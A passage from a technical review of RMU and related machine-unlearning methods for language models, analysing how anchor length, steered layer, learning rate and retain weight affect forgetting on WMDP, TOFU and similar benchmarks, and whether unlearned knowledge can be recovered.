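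Other concepts gave larger effects. Llama-3-8B refused 3.8% of a set of harmless instructions before unlearning, 4.8% after unlearning with a random vector, and 100% after unlearning with a refusal vector. When the prompt contained only a country's name, Zephyr-7B gave the capital in 24.6% of cases before unlearning, 11.2% with a random vector, and 69.0% with a vector for naming a country's capital.

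None of these test prompts concern pathogens or exploits. Harmless instructions still produced refusals, so the added vector must have affected a good deal of ordinary text as well as the forget topics. This is probably because the retain set consists of WikiText, so the retain loss does little to preserve behavior on prompts that look like chat instructions or bare country names. MMLU scores barely reflected the problem. The Llama model that refused everything still scored 62.5%, compared with 63.8% originally.

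A random vector presumably spreads in a similar way, with effects that a count of refusals can't detect. Such effects appeared in one case when Dang and colleagues asked unlearned models to label film reviews as positive or negative. One Mistral-7B model trained with a random vector answered with neither word on 93.2% of the positive reviews, whereas the original model always gave one of the two. A random direction is therefore not reliably neutral, although random-vector runs on the negative reviews and on Zephyr-7B had no such failure.

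The claim that direction is irrelevant is false for the model's behavior on other prompts, but it mostly holds for forgetting, as measured by WMDP, on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. On both models, the random and truthfulness vectors give WMDP scores within three points of each other. The claim looks weaker on Qwen2.5-7B, where a random vector lowered WMDP only from 64.4% to 58.8%, while a vector derived from prompts with five worked examples lowered it to 41.6%. However, the second vector also lowered MMLU by 13 points, so much of the difference may be general damage.

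Dang and colleagues also reversed the operation, training forget states toward a version of themselves with the concept removed:

M_frozen(t) − c·(M_frozen(t)·λ)·λ

The bracket measures how far the state already points along λ. WMDP fell to 32.9% on Zephyr-7B and 29.7% on Mistral-7B with the truthfulness vector, but stayed above 50% on both with a random vector. The truthfulness vector also lowered MMLU more than it did under addition. The formula makes this dependence on direction almost inevitable, because a random λ with coordinates of both signs is nearly at right angles to any given state, which leaves almost nothing to remove. If c is 1, removing the concept can only shorten the state, so forgetting would not require longer states. A much larger c would overshoot and add a long vector pointing the other way, so the value of c has to be checked before anyone uses this result against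 the length explanation.

Adding a concept vector to the original model as it runs, without training, changed its TruthfulQA scores but didn't produce selective forgetting. As the vector grew, MMLU and WMDP scores either stayed the same or fell together. The vector causes the disruption, and the trained MLPs make it selective by adding the vector more strongly on some text than on other text.

One test that could separate the candidate explanations is a long anchor in a direction that ordinary hidden states already use, and the addition experiments come close to it. The offset target also keeps the contents, so the text should break only if excessive length is the cause. WMDP accuracy fell to about chance, which favours excessive length, at least for accuracy. This evidence is not conclusive, because a hidden state at nine times the usual length is an unfamiliar input even when its direction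 is familiar.

No result yet shows whether a model steered in a meaningful direction still writes coherent sentences after losing the knowledge. Chen and colleagues scored only multiple-choice questions. The main experiments in *Beyond forgetting* do examine what unlearned models write, but on misconceptions, film reviews, arithmetic and everyday instructions. Scoring written answers to virology questions from the random and truthfulness models in the table would test this.

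## Comparisons of the steered layer, and the evidence on local editing

Most comparisons of the anchor keep the steered layer fixed, usually at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B. In their 2024 study, Dang and colleagues also varied the layer while keeping c at 6.5 and α at 1200. They ran RMU at every layer of the same model from 3 to 31, with 500 updates per run.

RMU lowered WMDP accuracy when it steered layers 3 to 10 but had little effect at layers 11 to 31. The length of the original hidden states seems to explain the difference. At the early layers, the hidden states of forget texts were at first shorter than the anchor, whose length was 6.5, and grew towards that length during training. At the deeper layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and their length did not change. Dang and colleagues conclude that the forget loss fails to converge when the original states are already longer than the anchor.

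Hidden states get longer with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream and rarely cancels what is already there. If n additions all had length a and were at right angles to one another, their sum would have length a√n. Growth in real models is less regular. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, *Selective Steering* (2026) found rapid growth in the early layers, a stable stretch in the middle and a steep rise near the output. Hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts had similar lengths, so a long hidden state does not indicate a hazardous topic in a model without unlearning.

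### Why long states stay long

The forget loss penalises states that are too long or too short, so training should shorten the long ones. Dang and colleagues report that it doesn't, but they don't explain why.

Part of the answer may be that adding a fixed vector reduces the forget loss so little at a deep layer. Suppose the ordinary state there has length 20 and is at right angles to u. The forget loss starts at 20² + 6.5², about 442. If training adds the whole anchor and removes nothing, the loss falls to 400, a drop of less than 10%. At an early layer where the state has length 1, the same addition cuts the loss from about 43 to 1.

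Adding the anchor in full would lengthen the deep state only from 20 to 21, which would hardly show in a plot of lengths, so a flat curve does not rule it out. The cosine with u would show whether the anchor was added, since it would be about 0.31 after a full addition and 0 if nothing had changed. In both cases the state would have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the original, which is enough to explain why accuracy barely fell.

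It is still unclear why training leaves the old contents in place, even though they account for nearly all of the remaining loss. To remove them, the trained matrices would have to cancel what every earlier layer has added to the stream. Much of that differs from token to token, but Dang and colleagues found that the average of a text's hidden states is long, which means the tokens share a large component that one fixed vector could cancel. The matrices can probably supply such a vector. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B at layer 15 toward its own states plus a random vector of length 35, with the same α and number of updates, and WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 29.9%.

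The fixed retain weight α may also contribute to the failure at deeper layers. In the example, a drift in the hidden states of ordinary text adds a retain penalty as large as the starting forget loss when it reaches 0.19 at the early layer and 0.61 at the deep layer. These drifts are 19% and 3% of the length of the states, so the same α protects ordinary text about six times as strictly at the deep layer. Repeating the sweep with a smaller α at the deeper layers would show how much of the failure comes from this.

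### Noise sensitivity and the size of the push

Dang and colleagues derive the need for a longer anchor from their measure of noise sensitivity, the relative change that added noise causes in a layer's output. It falls with depth in the original Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They reason that a less sensitive layer needs more noise to become equally random, so that c has to grow with the steered layer. (The paper prints "larger c" for early and later layers alike, evidently a slip, because the argument requires a smaller c early on.)

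Longer states alone could produce this fall, because noise of a given length has a smaller relative effect on a longer state. If the states at a deep layer are 20 times as long as those at an early layer, the noise must also be 20 times as long to have the same relative effect.

Dang and colleagues add noise at one layer, l, and measure the sensitivity of later layers, k. A fall in sensitivity as k increases may show that later layers dilute an early disturbance. But the choice of steered layer depends on how the model responds to a disturbance that starts at a deeper layer. Adding noise at each layer in turn and recording the change in the final logits would test that directly.

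The sweep is consistent with the explanation that RMU's effect comes from the hidden state's excessive length, since the anchor works where it outweighs the rest of the state. But the sweep can't rule out lost context as the cause. The forget loss didn't converge in the deeper runs, so the hidden states there also stayed different from one another.

The offset target in *Beyond forgetting* avoids this problem because it is the model's original state plus a vector. Dang and colleagues tuned c separately at three layers of Zephyr-7B. The original model's accuracy was 54.4% on WMDP and 58.4% on MMLU.

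| Steered layer | c | Random vector: WMDP | Random vector: MMLU | Truthfulness vector: WMDP | Truthfulness vector: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 25.6 | 55.9 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| 15 | 35 | 29.9 | 55.5 | 30.1 | 55.6 |
| 30 | 2,600 | 47.9 | 58.7 | 32.0 | 57.2 |

From layer 7 to layer 15, c rises 2.5-fold and the effect stays nearly as strong. At layer 30, c jumps to 2,600, but a much smaller value might also have worked, because the search there only covered values from 2,500 to 2,900. The random vector's result also suggests that training fell well short of its target. If every forget state had gained a vector 2,600 long, the question's own contribution would probably have been negligible after the final normalisation, and the model could hardly have scored 47.9%.

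The truthfulness vector did 16 points better than the random one at layer 30, but about the same at layer 15. Direction may matter more near the output, where only one layer remains to turn a disturbance into confused text. The evidence for this is weak because there was only one run of each kind.

None of these comparisons between layers measured fluency. Dang and colleagues scored written answers to TruthfulQA questions at layers 7, 15 and 30, but only by their word overlap with reference answers. They assessed writing quality only at layer 7, using another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to pick the more grammatical of two answers. On WMDP questions, it often picked the answer from a model steered with a concept vector over the answer from one steered with a random vector. On MMLU questions, the concept vectors made the text worse. These pairwise comparisons don't show whether the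 better answer was fluent, but they suggest that the steering direction affects how badly the text breaks down.

### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues' remedy for the deeper layers is Adaptive RMU, which replaces the fixed anchor length c with one that depends on the text:

anchor for text x = β · ‖h_frozen(x)‖ · u

Here h_frozen(x) is the average of the original model's hidden states over the tokens of x, at the steered layer. Dang and colleagues tried β = 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5. With β = 5, the anchor is always five times as long as the average original state. If training only adds the anchor to a state at right angles to it, the forget loss falls by 96% at any depth. The strictness of a fixed α relative to the length of the states also no longer changes with depth.

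When steering layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU scored 23.7% on WMDP-Bio, 26.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 55.0% on MMLU. RMU scored 28.8%, 28.8% and 56.8% in the same study. Adaptive RMU removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge but lost 1.8 points more on general knowledge. A longer anchor could explain both differences. With β = 5, the anchor is longer than 6.5 whenever the average state is longer than 1.3, and Dang and colleagues did not retune c for the comparison.

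Adaptive RMU's gains over RMU are larger when averaged across layers. Over layers 3 to 10, it lowered biology accuracy by 13.1 points more than RMU did, and cybersecurity accuracy by 3.6 points more. Over layers 11 to 31, the extra drops were 15.6 and 9.6 points. The 13.1-point difference also qualifies the claim that plain RMU works at layers 3 to 10. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy, so RMU's average biology accuracy over those layers must have been around 38% or higher. RMU must therefore have worked much less well at some of those eight layers than at layer 7.

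If relative length were all that mattered, an anchor five times as long as the state should work equally well everywhere. Dang and colleagues also ran Adaptive RMU on three other models, and the biology scores (in percent, for a selection of layers) show that it doesn't:

| Steered layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
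| 6 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| 8 | 63.3 | 33.7 | 24.5 |
| 9 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 27.2 | 44.4 | 25.4 |
| 18 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 56.4 |
| 21 | 41.0 | 33.7 | 42.0 |
| 25 | 39.2 | 69.6 | 57.5 |
| 31 | 64.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |

Steering the last layer had almost no effect in any of the three models. On Llama-3-8B, biology accuracy fell below 40% for only 8 of the 29 choices of steered layer, so describing Adaptive RMU as effective at most layers overstates the result for that model. Low scores sometimes came with a loss of general ability. Steering layer 15 lowered MMLU by 12 points on Yi-6B and by 14 on Mistral-7B.

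A target five times as long as the state is also longer in absolute terms at deeper layers, and 500 updates may not be enough to reach it. The results for Yi-6B suggest that training can fall short in this way even early in the network. Steering layer 7 or layer 9 brought scores close to chance, while steering layer 8 left the model almost unchanged. The layer 8 run trained layers 6, 7 and 8, each of which was also trained in at least one of the two successful runs. This looks like a failed training run, but Dang and colleagues give only one figure per layer, so we can't tell how often such failures happen.

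### What success at a layer reveals

The Mistral-7B results in the table suggest that the layers where steering works are not necessarily where the model stores biology. Steering layer 3, 6, 9 or 15 left biology accuracy at 28% or lower. Those four runs trained layers 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 13–15, which have no weights in common. If the facts were stored in only one of these groups, changing the other three shouldn't have affected them.

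To answer a virology question, the model has to represent the question, retrieve the relevant fact and match it with a letter. This computation passes through every layer and can fail at any of them, and a long vector in the residual stream can disrupt every step that comes after it. A layer that works well for RMU is therefore a good place to disrupt the computation, but the facts may be stored earlier, later or in many places at once. In the released Zephyr-7B model, removing the added direction restored about 71% of the lost biology accuracy without changing the weights of the later layers, which supports this view.

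Which layers work also depends on the choice of retain texts. When Dang and colleagues replaced WikiText with the biology and cybersecurity retain sets, Adaptive RMU stopped working on Zephyr-7B at nearly every layer. Layers 6 and 10 still brought the biology score below 30%, but MMLU fell to about 30% too. The new retain texts were harder for training to tell apart from the forget texts, although the original model stored its biology knowledge in the same place throughout. In a sample of 1,000 documents from each set, about 21% of the single words in the biology retain texts also occurred in the forget texts. For cybersecurity, the figure was about 28%.

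*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Dosajh and Sanghi, 2025), a competition entry, found that different layers worked best. Dosajh and Sanghi applied Adaptive RMU to OLMo-1B, a 16-layer model that the organisers had trained to memorise invented stories, personal details and real documents. They tried every set of three consecutive layers, and layers 12 to 14 gave the best overall score. For the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version, they name layers 24 to 26. They infer that personal facts such as phone numbers are easier to unlearn in later layers, and hazardous knowledge in earlier ones.

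Their score is the average of three measures, and only one of them favours the late layers:

| Trained layers, OLMo-1B | Forgetting and retention | Privacy | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |

Layers 5 to 7 did best on forgetting and retention, the measure that comes closest to testing whether the facts are gone. The privacy measure comes from an attack that uses the model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. The score is highest when the attack does no better than chance. The attack can also succeed when the loss on forget texts is unusually high, as it would be in a model that writes gibberish about them. So the late layers may have scored best because steering there disturbs the text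 less. The MMLU results can't be used to test this explanation, because this small model scored near chance whichever layers were trained.

### Locating facts before editing them

The standard tool for studying where models store facts is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, before RMU existed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Normally the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then reruns the noisy prompt, but copies the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run at one token. The tracing effect for those layers and that token is the amount by which the probability recovers.

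Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in fairly early MLP layers and chose those layers for their editing method, ROME. ROME makes a model state a new, false answer by altering the output matrix of a single MLP, the same kind of matrix that RMU trains. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default and works very well there.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing explains why edits succeed. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it at nine different layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Success averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Facts that tracing placed at layer 6 were no easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to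 zero at most other layers.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Since nearly every layer scored above 96% on average, much of that variation presumably comes from the last layer. In practice, ROME can override a fact by editing any of many layers, including some where tracing finds no sign of the fact.

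Hase and colleagues also tested other editing tasks, including erasing a fact, which is different from installing a false answer. Tracing results correlated with editing success in only one of these tasks, which used noisy prompts and was designed to resemble tracing. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Many unlearning methods still begin by locating the knowledge, as *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposed. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) averages causal traces over 1,000 prompts and trains the layers with the largest effects. *KUDA* (2026), which shifts hidden states as RMU does, found that naive choices of layer removed less knowledge than layers chosen by tracing and harmed the model's general usefulness more. Choosing deeper layers didn't reliably help. These findings are compatible with the GPT-J result that tracing failed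 to predict the best layer for each individual fact. An average over many facts can still identify layers that are good to train for some other reason, such as the length of their hidden states or the number of layers left after them.

### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores its facts, so a method tested on one may fail because it located them wrongly. Two recent studies avoid this problem by teaching a model new facts while allowing only chosen weights to change.

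In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested four methods, including RMU, on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. They used TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, and first trained each model on the 90% of the questions it was supposed to keep. They then picked a random 10% of the rows of the MLP output matrices, across the whole model, and trained only those rows on the remaining questions. Finally, they ran unlearning on these questions twice, once by training the rows that held the answers and once by training a different random 10% of rows.

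Using the correct rows instead of the wrong ones made no measurable difference. Lee and colleagues scored each run by the area under a curve that plots what the model keeps against what it forgets. For RMU on Llama, the score was 0.502 with the correct rows and 0.506 with the wrong ones. On OLMo, the scores were 0.439 and 0.437. No comparison, for any method, came close to statistical significance. With five runs per setting and a spread of up to 0.03 between them, only a small advantage could have gone undetected.

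They also tried a loss that directly trains each MLP's output to match that of a model that never learned the facts. Training the wrong rows reproduced those outputs about as well as training the right ones. Evidently, different sets of weights can produce the same change in behavior, as disjoint groups of layers did in Mistral-7B.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used a different measure and reached a more favourable view of localisation. They planted the personal details of invented people in randomly chosen individual weights of two OLMo models, then applied three existing unlearning methods and checked which weights changed most. Their precision score is the probability that a weight holding the facts changed more than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The best existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the facts well. A simple method confined to the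 correct weights scored 0.915.

The difference appeared when they tried to recover the facts. They trained each unlearned model on details of other invented people, then prompted it 200 times about each of 100 people whose details it was supposed to have unlearned. The method with access to the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best ordinary method generally did equally well.

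These results can both be right, because Lee and colleagues measured what a model forgets and keeps during unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues measured what returns after further training. Changes at many different places in a model can suppress a fact, but removing it so that it doesn't come back may require changing the weights that hold it. The evidence for that requirement is limited, because *LACUNA* mainly compares different methods. A fairer control would apply the same simple method to an equal number of weights that don't hold the fact.

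Work on naturally learned knowledge supports the same conclusion. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified vectors that encode particular concepts in the weights of two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to attacks. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. It distinguishes whether a layer causally affects an answer from whether it stores knowledge that can be edited. The paper therefore supplements tracing with tests on the weights, including moving weights from one model to another, and finds that the choice of MLP layers matters for forgetting one identity without harming others.

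Boglioni and colleagues did not test RMU, but RMU's design limits how well it could score on their measure. They spread the planted facts over nearly all of the model's layers, whereas RMU trains three matrices that make up about 2% of a 7-billion-parameter model. At least nine-tenths of the weights that hold the facts would remain unchanged, whichever layer RMU steered.

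## Whether training reaches the anchor: learning rate, steps and retain weight

With Adaptive RMU on Yi-6B, steering layer 7 or 9 worked but steering layer 8 did almost nothing, so the choice of anchor and layer doesn't fully determine the outcome. Training also has to move the hidden states to the anchor, and how close they get depends on the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight change), the number of updates and the retain weight α.

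### Where the two losses balance

As the hidden states on forget texts approach the anchor, the forget loss shrinks. The retain loss grows from zero, because the weight changes that move these states also somewhat move the hidden states on ordinary text.

A simplified model shows where this ends. Suppose that moving the forget states by some distance always moves ordinary states by a fraction ρ of that distance. If the forget states start at distance D from the anchor and have covered a fraction x of it, the total loss is

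D² × [(1 − x)² + α·ρ²·x²]

which is lowest at x = 1/(1 + α·ρ²). The table gives this balance point for two retain weights. "Drift" is the movement of ordinary states as a percentage of D.

| ρ | Distance covered, α = 1200 | Drift | Distance covered, α = 200 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 0.9% | 98% | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 48% | 1.4% | 85% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.8% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

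At α = 1200, the published value for Zephyr-7B, the forget states move most of the way to the anchor only if changing the weights affects ordinary text about a hundredth as much as forget text. A smaller α lets them move further but increases drift. In this model, the anchor length c changes the amount of drift, D, but not the share of the distance covered, x.

The learning rate and the number of updates don't appear in the formula either, but they determine whether a run reaches the balance point and how much it disturbs the model along the way.

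### How far the weights can move

AdamW scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so an update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Dang and colleagues trained their models for 500 updates at a learning rate of 5e-5, so no weight could move by much more than 0.025 in total. A longer anchor increases the forget loss but not the size of these steps. At the same learning rate, an anchor of length 300 should therefore take many more updates to reach than one of length 6.5, unless the neurons that supply it are much more active.

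This rule also explains why a high learning rate harms ordinary text. The first update comes from the forget loss alone, and AdamW moves selective and unselective weights by about the same amount. The retain loss can pull the unselective weights back only afterwards. Later, near the balance point, a weight's gradient changes sign from batch to batch, and the optimiser still moves the weight by up to the learning rate at each step, so if the learning rate is high, the model's activations on ordinary text never settle.

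The published time courses show that the number of updates matters. In Yi-34B, the forget states lengthened sharply only after about 200 updates. At the same settings, a run of 150 updates, the shortest that Li and colleagues tried, would have stopped before this jump and might have wrongly suggested that RMU doesn't work on this model.

Dang and colleagues describe the hidden state's length at early layers of Zephyr-7B as growing exponentially until it approaches c. Steps of constant size would produce steadier growth. The difference may arise because adding a vector at right angles to a hidden state hardly lengthens the state until the vector is nearly as long. The three trained layers could also reinforce one another, because a change in one layer's output alters neuron activity in the next. Plotting the hidden state's cosine with u at each step would show whether steering begins well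 before the length jumps.

### A sweep over learning rates

If every run reached the balance point, the learning rate would hardly affect the result. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report figures that can test this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. (They are not the group that planted facts in selected rows of MLP matrices.) They studied whether knowledge stays out of a model more reliably if a fresh network learns to imitate the unlearned one. To find good unlearned models to imitate, they ran RMU at eight learning rates on each of two tasks, with 500 steps per run.

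Both models were small, with 14 layers, and the researchers had trained them themselves. The arithmetic model had about 300 million parameters and was supposed to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The anchor length was 6 and α was 200. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the eight learning rates.

| Learning rate | Multiplication and division (forget) | Addition and subtraction (retain) |
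|---|---|---|
| Before RMU | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| 6e-6 | 22.8 | 75.8 |
| 8e-6 | 6.8 | 61.5 |
| 9e-6 | 3.5 | 52.0 |
| 1e-5 | 2.5 | 44.3 |
| 2e-5 | 0 | 14.0 |
| 4e-5 | 0 | 5.0 |

At a learning rate of 6e-6, the model showed partial forgetting and moderate damage, but at 2e-5, just over three times higher, it could barely add. No rate tested removed multiplication while leaving addition intact, and Lee and colleagues chose 8e-6 as the best compromise. MaxEnt, which trains the output probabilities on forget texts towards uniformity, did better on the same model, scoring 1.3% on the forget task and 80% on the retain task.

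The language task was to make a model with about 100 million parameters, which had learned English and Korean, forget Korean. The anchor length was 6.5 and α was 1200, the values published for Zephyr-7B. The scores are losses, so higher means worse prediction. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would score about 12.5.

| Learning rate | Korean loss (forget) | English loss (retain) |
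|---|---|---|
| Before RMU | 3.47 | 4.94 |
| 1e-5 | 7.27 | 5.46 |
| 2e-5 | 8.85 | 6.10 |
| 3e-5 | 9.81 | 6.85 |
| 5e-5 | 10.68 | 8.40 |
| 7e-5 | 10.96 | 9.49 |

At a learning rate of 1e-5, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose 45-fold on Korean and 1.7-fold on English, which is fairly selective. At 7e-5, it rose about 1,800-fold on Korean but also 95-fold on English. Above 3e-5, each increase in the learning rate raised the English loss by more than the Korean loss.

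The learning rate has such a strong effect that many of these runs can't have ended at a common balance point. Runs at low rates may have stopped short of it, and those at high rates probably ended somewhere worse. If a run with α = 1200 finishes with a lower total loss than it started with, the typical drift of ordinary hidden states can't exceed D/√1200, or about 3% of the starting distance to the anchor. Even if the hidden states were only a sixth as long as the anchor, this drift would be less than a fifth of their length. A shift that small probably wouldn't leave the model almost unable to predict English. The final values of the two loss terms would show whether the large steps had prevented the retain loss from limiting the drift.

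These results come from small models and may not carry over to models with billions of parameters. The set-up was also unusual for RMU. Lee and colleagues trained layers 5 to 11, half of each network, and applied the loss at layer 11, so few layers remained above it. MaxEnt raised the same language model's Korean loss to 12.38 but its English loss only to 4.99, so small size alone doesn't explain the damage. The network evidently distinguished the two languages, but RMU at these settings made poor use of the distinction.

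The sweep also does not measure the breakdown of generated text. A high loss on Korean documents shows that the model predicts them badly, but a model with that loss could write endless repetition, random words or fluent English.

### RMU on GPT-2 and Qwen3

An RMU run can also lower its loss without changing the model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million) the birth cities of invented people, then tried to make them forget some of these facts. There were twelve possible cities, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

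Kaleem counted a run as successful if it met three conditions at the same training step. Accuracy on the forget people had to be at most 15%, accuracy on the retain people at least 80% of its earlier value, and perplexity on ordinary sentences at most 1.2 times its earlier value. RMU failed to meet these conditions on GPT-2 in three configurations. Accuracy on the forget people never fell below 99% before perplexity passed the limit.

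The first attempt applied the usual loss, averaged over all tokens, at layer 6 of 12. Nearly all of the update went into moving the hidden state at the first position. In GPT-2 this position is an attention sink: heads attend to it heavily whatever the text is about. Its hidden state had a length of about 3,000, compared with about 87 at other positions.

The loss squares distances, which magnifies this difference. In a prompt of ten tokens with an anchor of length 300, the first position would account for about 91% of the starting forget loss. Training could therefore greatly reduce the average loss by changing the activation at one token that carries little information about anyone's birthplace. Perplexity rose because every text has a first position and the attention heads depend on it, but accuracy on the people to be forgotten stayed at 100%.

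For the second attempt, Kaleem left the first position and the padding out of the loss. The wording was still an obstacle, because prompts about forget and retain people used the same templates, such as a name followed by "was born in the city of". The forget loss pushed the hidden states of these shared words towards the anchor while the retain loss held them in place. In the simplified model, ρ is close to 1 for such tokens, so training makes almost no progress on them. Accuracy on the forget people ended at 99%.

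WMDP training has less of this problem because research papers and WikiText share common words but not whole sentences. The standard loss steers those common words too.

The third attempt applied the forget loss only at the last token of the prompt and at the answer, and moved it to block 9, the first block where a linear probe could read off the city. This also failed on GPT-2. The same approach only just worked on Qwen3, at block 21 of 28, and Kaleem had to raise the step limit from 600 to 1,500. With a learning rate of 2e-4, the run met the conditions at step 1,000, when accuracy on the forget people was 14.9% and perplexity was 1.195 times its earlier value.

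The success on Qwen3 is a single run, and GPT-2 and Qwen3 differ in many ways besides size, so we can't tell from this comparison what made the difference. The two diagnosed failures still show that the forget loss can fail to track the model's answers, for reasons that a loss curve would not reveal.

### Learning rates in different studies

Published learning rates for RMU differ by a factor of almost 100. The table lists four runs, and its fifth column gives the learning rate times the number of updates. This product is a rough upper bound on how far any weight could have moved if the rate stayed constant.

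| Source | Model | Learning rate | Updates | Product | Anchor length c | Retain weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 5e-5 | 500 | 0.025 | 6.5 | 1200 |
| Lee and colleagues | 300M arithmetic model | 8e-6 | 500 | 0.004 | 6 | 200 |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, biology | 5e-5 | 90 | 0.0045 | 80 | 1 |
| Kaleem | Qwen3-0.6B | 2e-4 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 3.5 times the mean state length | – |

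Other runs, on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J-6B, used even higher learning rates, between 5e-4 and 8e-4. They targeted single tokens from email addresses and synthetic social security numbers instead of whole documents. Their anchor lengths ranged from 0.16 to 1,000 and their retain weights from 1 to 1,000.

The same learning rate can move the hidden states by very different amounts in two models, so it is not a reliable way to rank these runs from gentle to aggressive. The effect of a weight change on the hidden state depends on how active the weight's neuron is. The total movement also depends on how many layers train, how far away the anchor is, how heavily α weights the retain loss, and whether the loss covers every token or only one. A rate of 2e-5 almost destroyed the 300M model's ability to add, while 5e-5 for the same number of steps lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by little more than a point.

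Retain weights are also hard to compare. For Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues multiply the retain loss by α and the forget loss by 1 − α, so their α = 0.5 corresponds to a retain weight of 1. A weight that small does little to counter the forget loss. In the simplified model with ρ = 0.1, the forget states would cover 99% of the distance to the anchor, and ordinary states would drift by almost 10% of that distance. Stopping after 90 updates, rather than a large α, may have protected ordinary text.

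The cybersecurity runs on Gemma-2-2B isolate the effect of the retain weight better, because three selected settings used the same learning rate, 2e-5. Their equivalent retain weights were 1, 0.25 and 0.11. The model kept the most general knowledge, measured on part of MMLU, at 1 and the least at 0.11, as expected from the balance between the losses.

A convincing comparison would vary the learning rate, the number of steps and α separately on one model, and record the forget loss, the retain loss and text samples at regular intervals. It would also show whether the text breaks down gradually as the hidden states approach the anchor or suddenly at some distance from it.

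### What a falling loss does not prove

A large percentage drop in the forget loss is weak evidence that the hidden states have collapsed, because adding the anchor to the original states can cause such a drop without removing anything from them. If an original state has length 10 and the anchor has length 300 at right angles to it, this addition alone lowers the loss by 99.9%. A better test compares the final loss with the spread of the original states around their average. Only a loss well below that spread shows that training has removed most of the differences between tokens.

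Even if the model really does collapse on the training texts, it might not collapse on the test questions. Lee and colleagues found it hard to make Gemma-2-2B unlearn with the WMDP forget and retain texts and public substitutes, especially in biology. They attribute this to the many differences between the forget and retain sets that are unrelated to hazardous knowledge. A model can learn to use those differences to tell the sets apart, reach a low loss, and still answer the benchmark questions as before. The problem was worse for other methods than for RMU, but RMU's loss has the same weakness. If the early layers mainly detect the style of a research paper, a short exam question may not trigger the steering.

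To reduce these differences, they had a Gemini model write questions and answers from both sets of texts. The generated forget questions became the new forget set. The new retain set was half generated questions on harmless material from the same field and half WikiText. This makes the format less useful as a cue, so a low loss should depend more on the subject matter.

Even after a successful run, the model may still hold the knowledge. After RMU on Qwen3, a linear probe on the hidden states identified the forget people's cities only 10% of the time, the same as for a model that had never learned them. Kaleem then retrained the RMU model on half of the forget people. Its accuracy on the other half rose much more than that of the never-taught model, and even more than that of the model before unlearning. The exact size of this advantage is uncertain because the comparison used only one never-taught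 model.

The training set-up makes this recovery less surprising. Training changed only the MLPs in blocks 18 to 20, so whatever the model computed about a person before block 18 stayed intact. The forget loss also ignored the tokens of the person's name, and the later layers could still attend to those tokens.

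## Altered objectives as a test of the cause

If text breaks down because RMU pulls every hidden state to one point, a model trained to forget as much without that pull should produce better sentences on the same topics. A clean test would train two models to the same forgetting score, changing only the forget loss, and compare their written answers. The recent alternatives to RMU all change other things too, and only some of their developers examined the text their models produce.

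### Independence from the next token

PINT, the training method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose, uses the dependence measure HSIC directly as its forget loss:

L = λ·HSIC(final-layer states, next tokens) + L_retain

The retain loss has the same form as RMU's, but both terms apply to the final layer. There is no anchor, so the hidden states can stay spread out and keep their usual length, provided they no longer predict the next token in the forget texts.

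One question in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, asks about an author's parents, who were a florist and a game developer. After PINT, Llama-3.2-1B answered in a fluent sentence that the father was an actor and the mother a professor of literature. A model trained without this author also gave a made-up answer, that the parents were a doctor and a military officer. Shkabrii and colleagues chose both the question and the PINT setting by fixed rules, so they didn't pick the example for its fluency.

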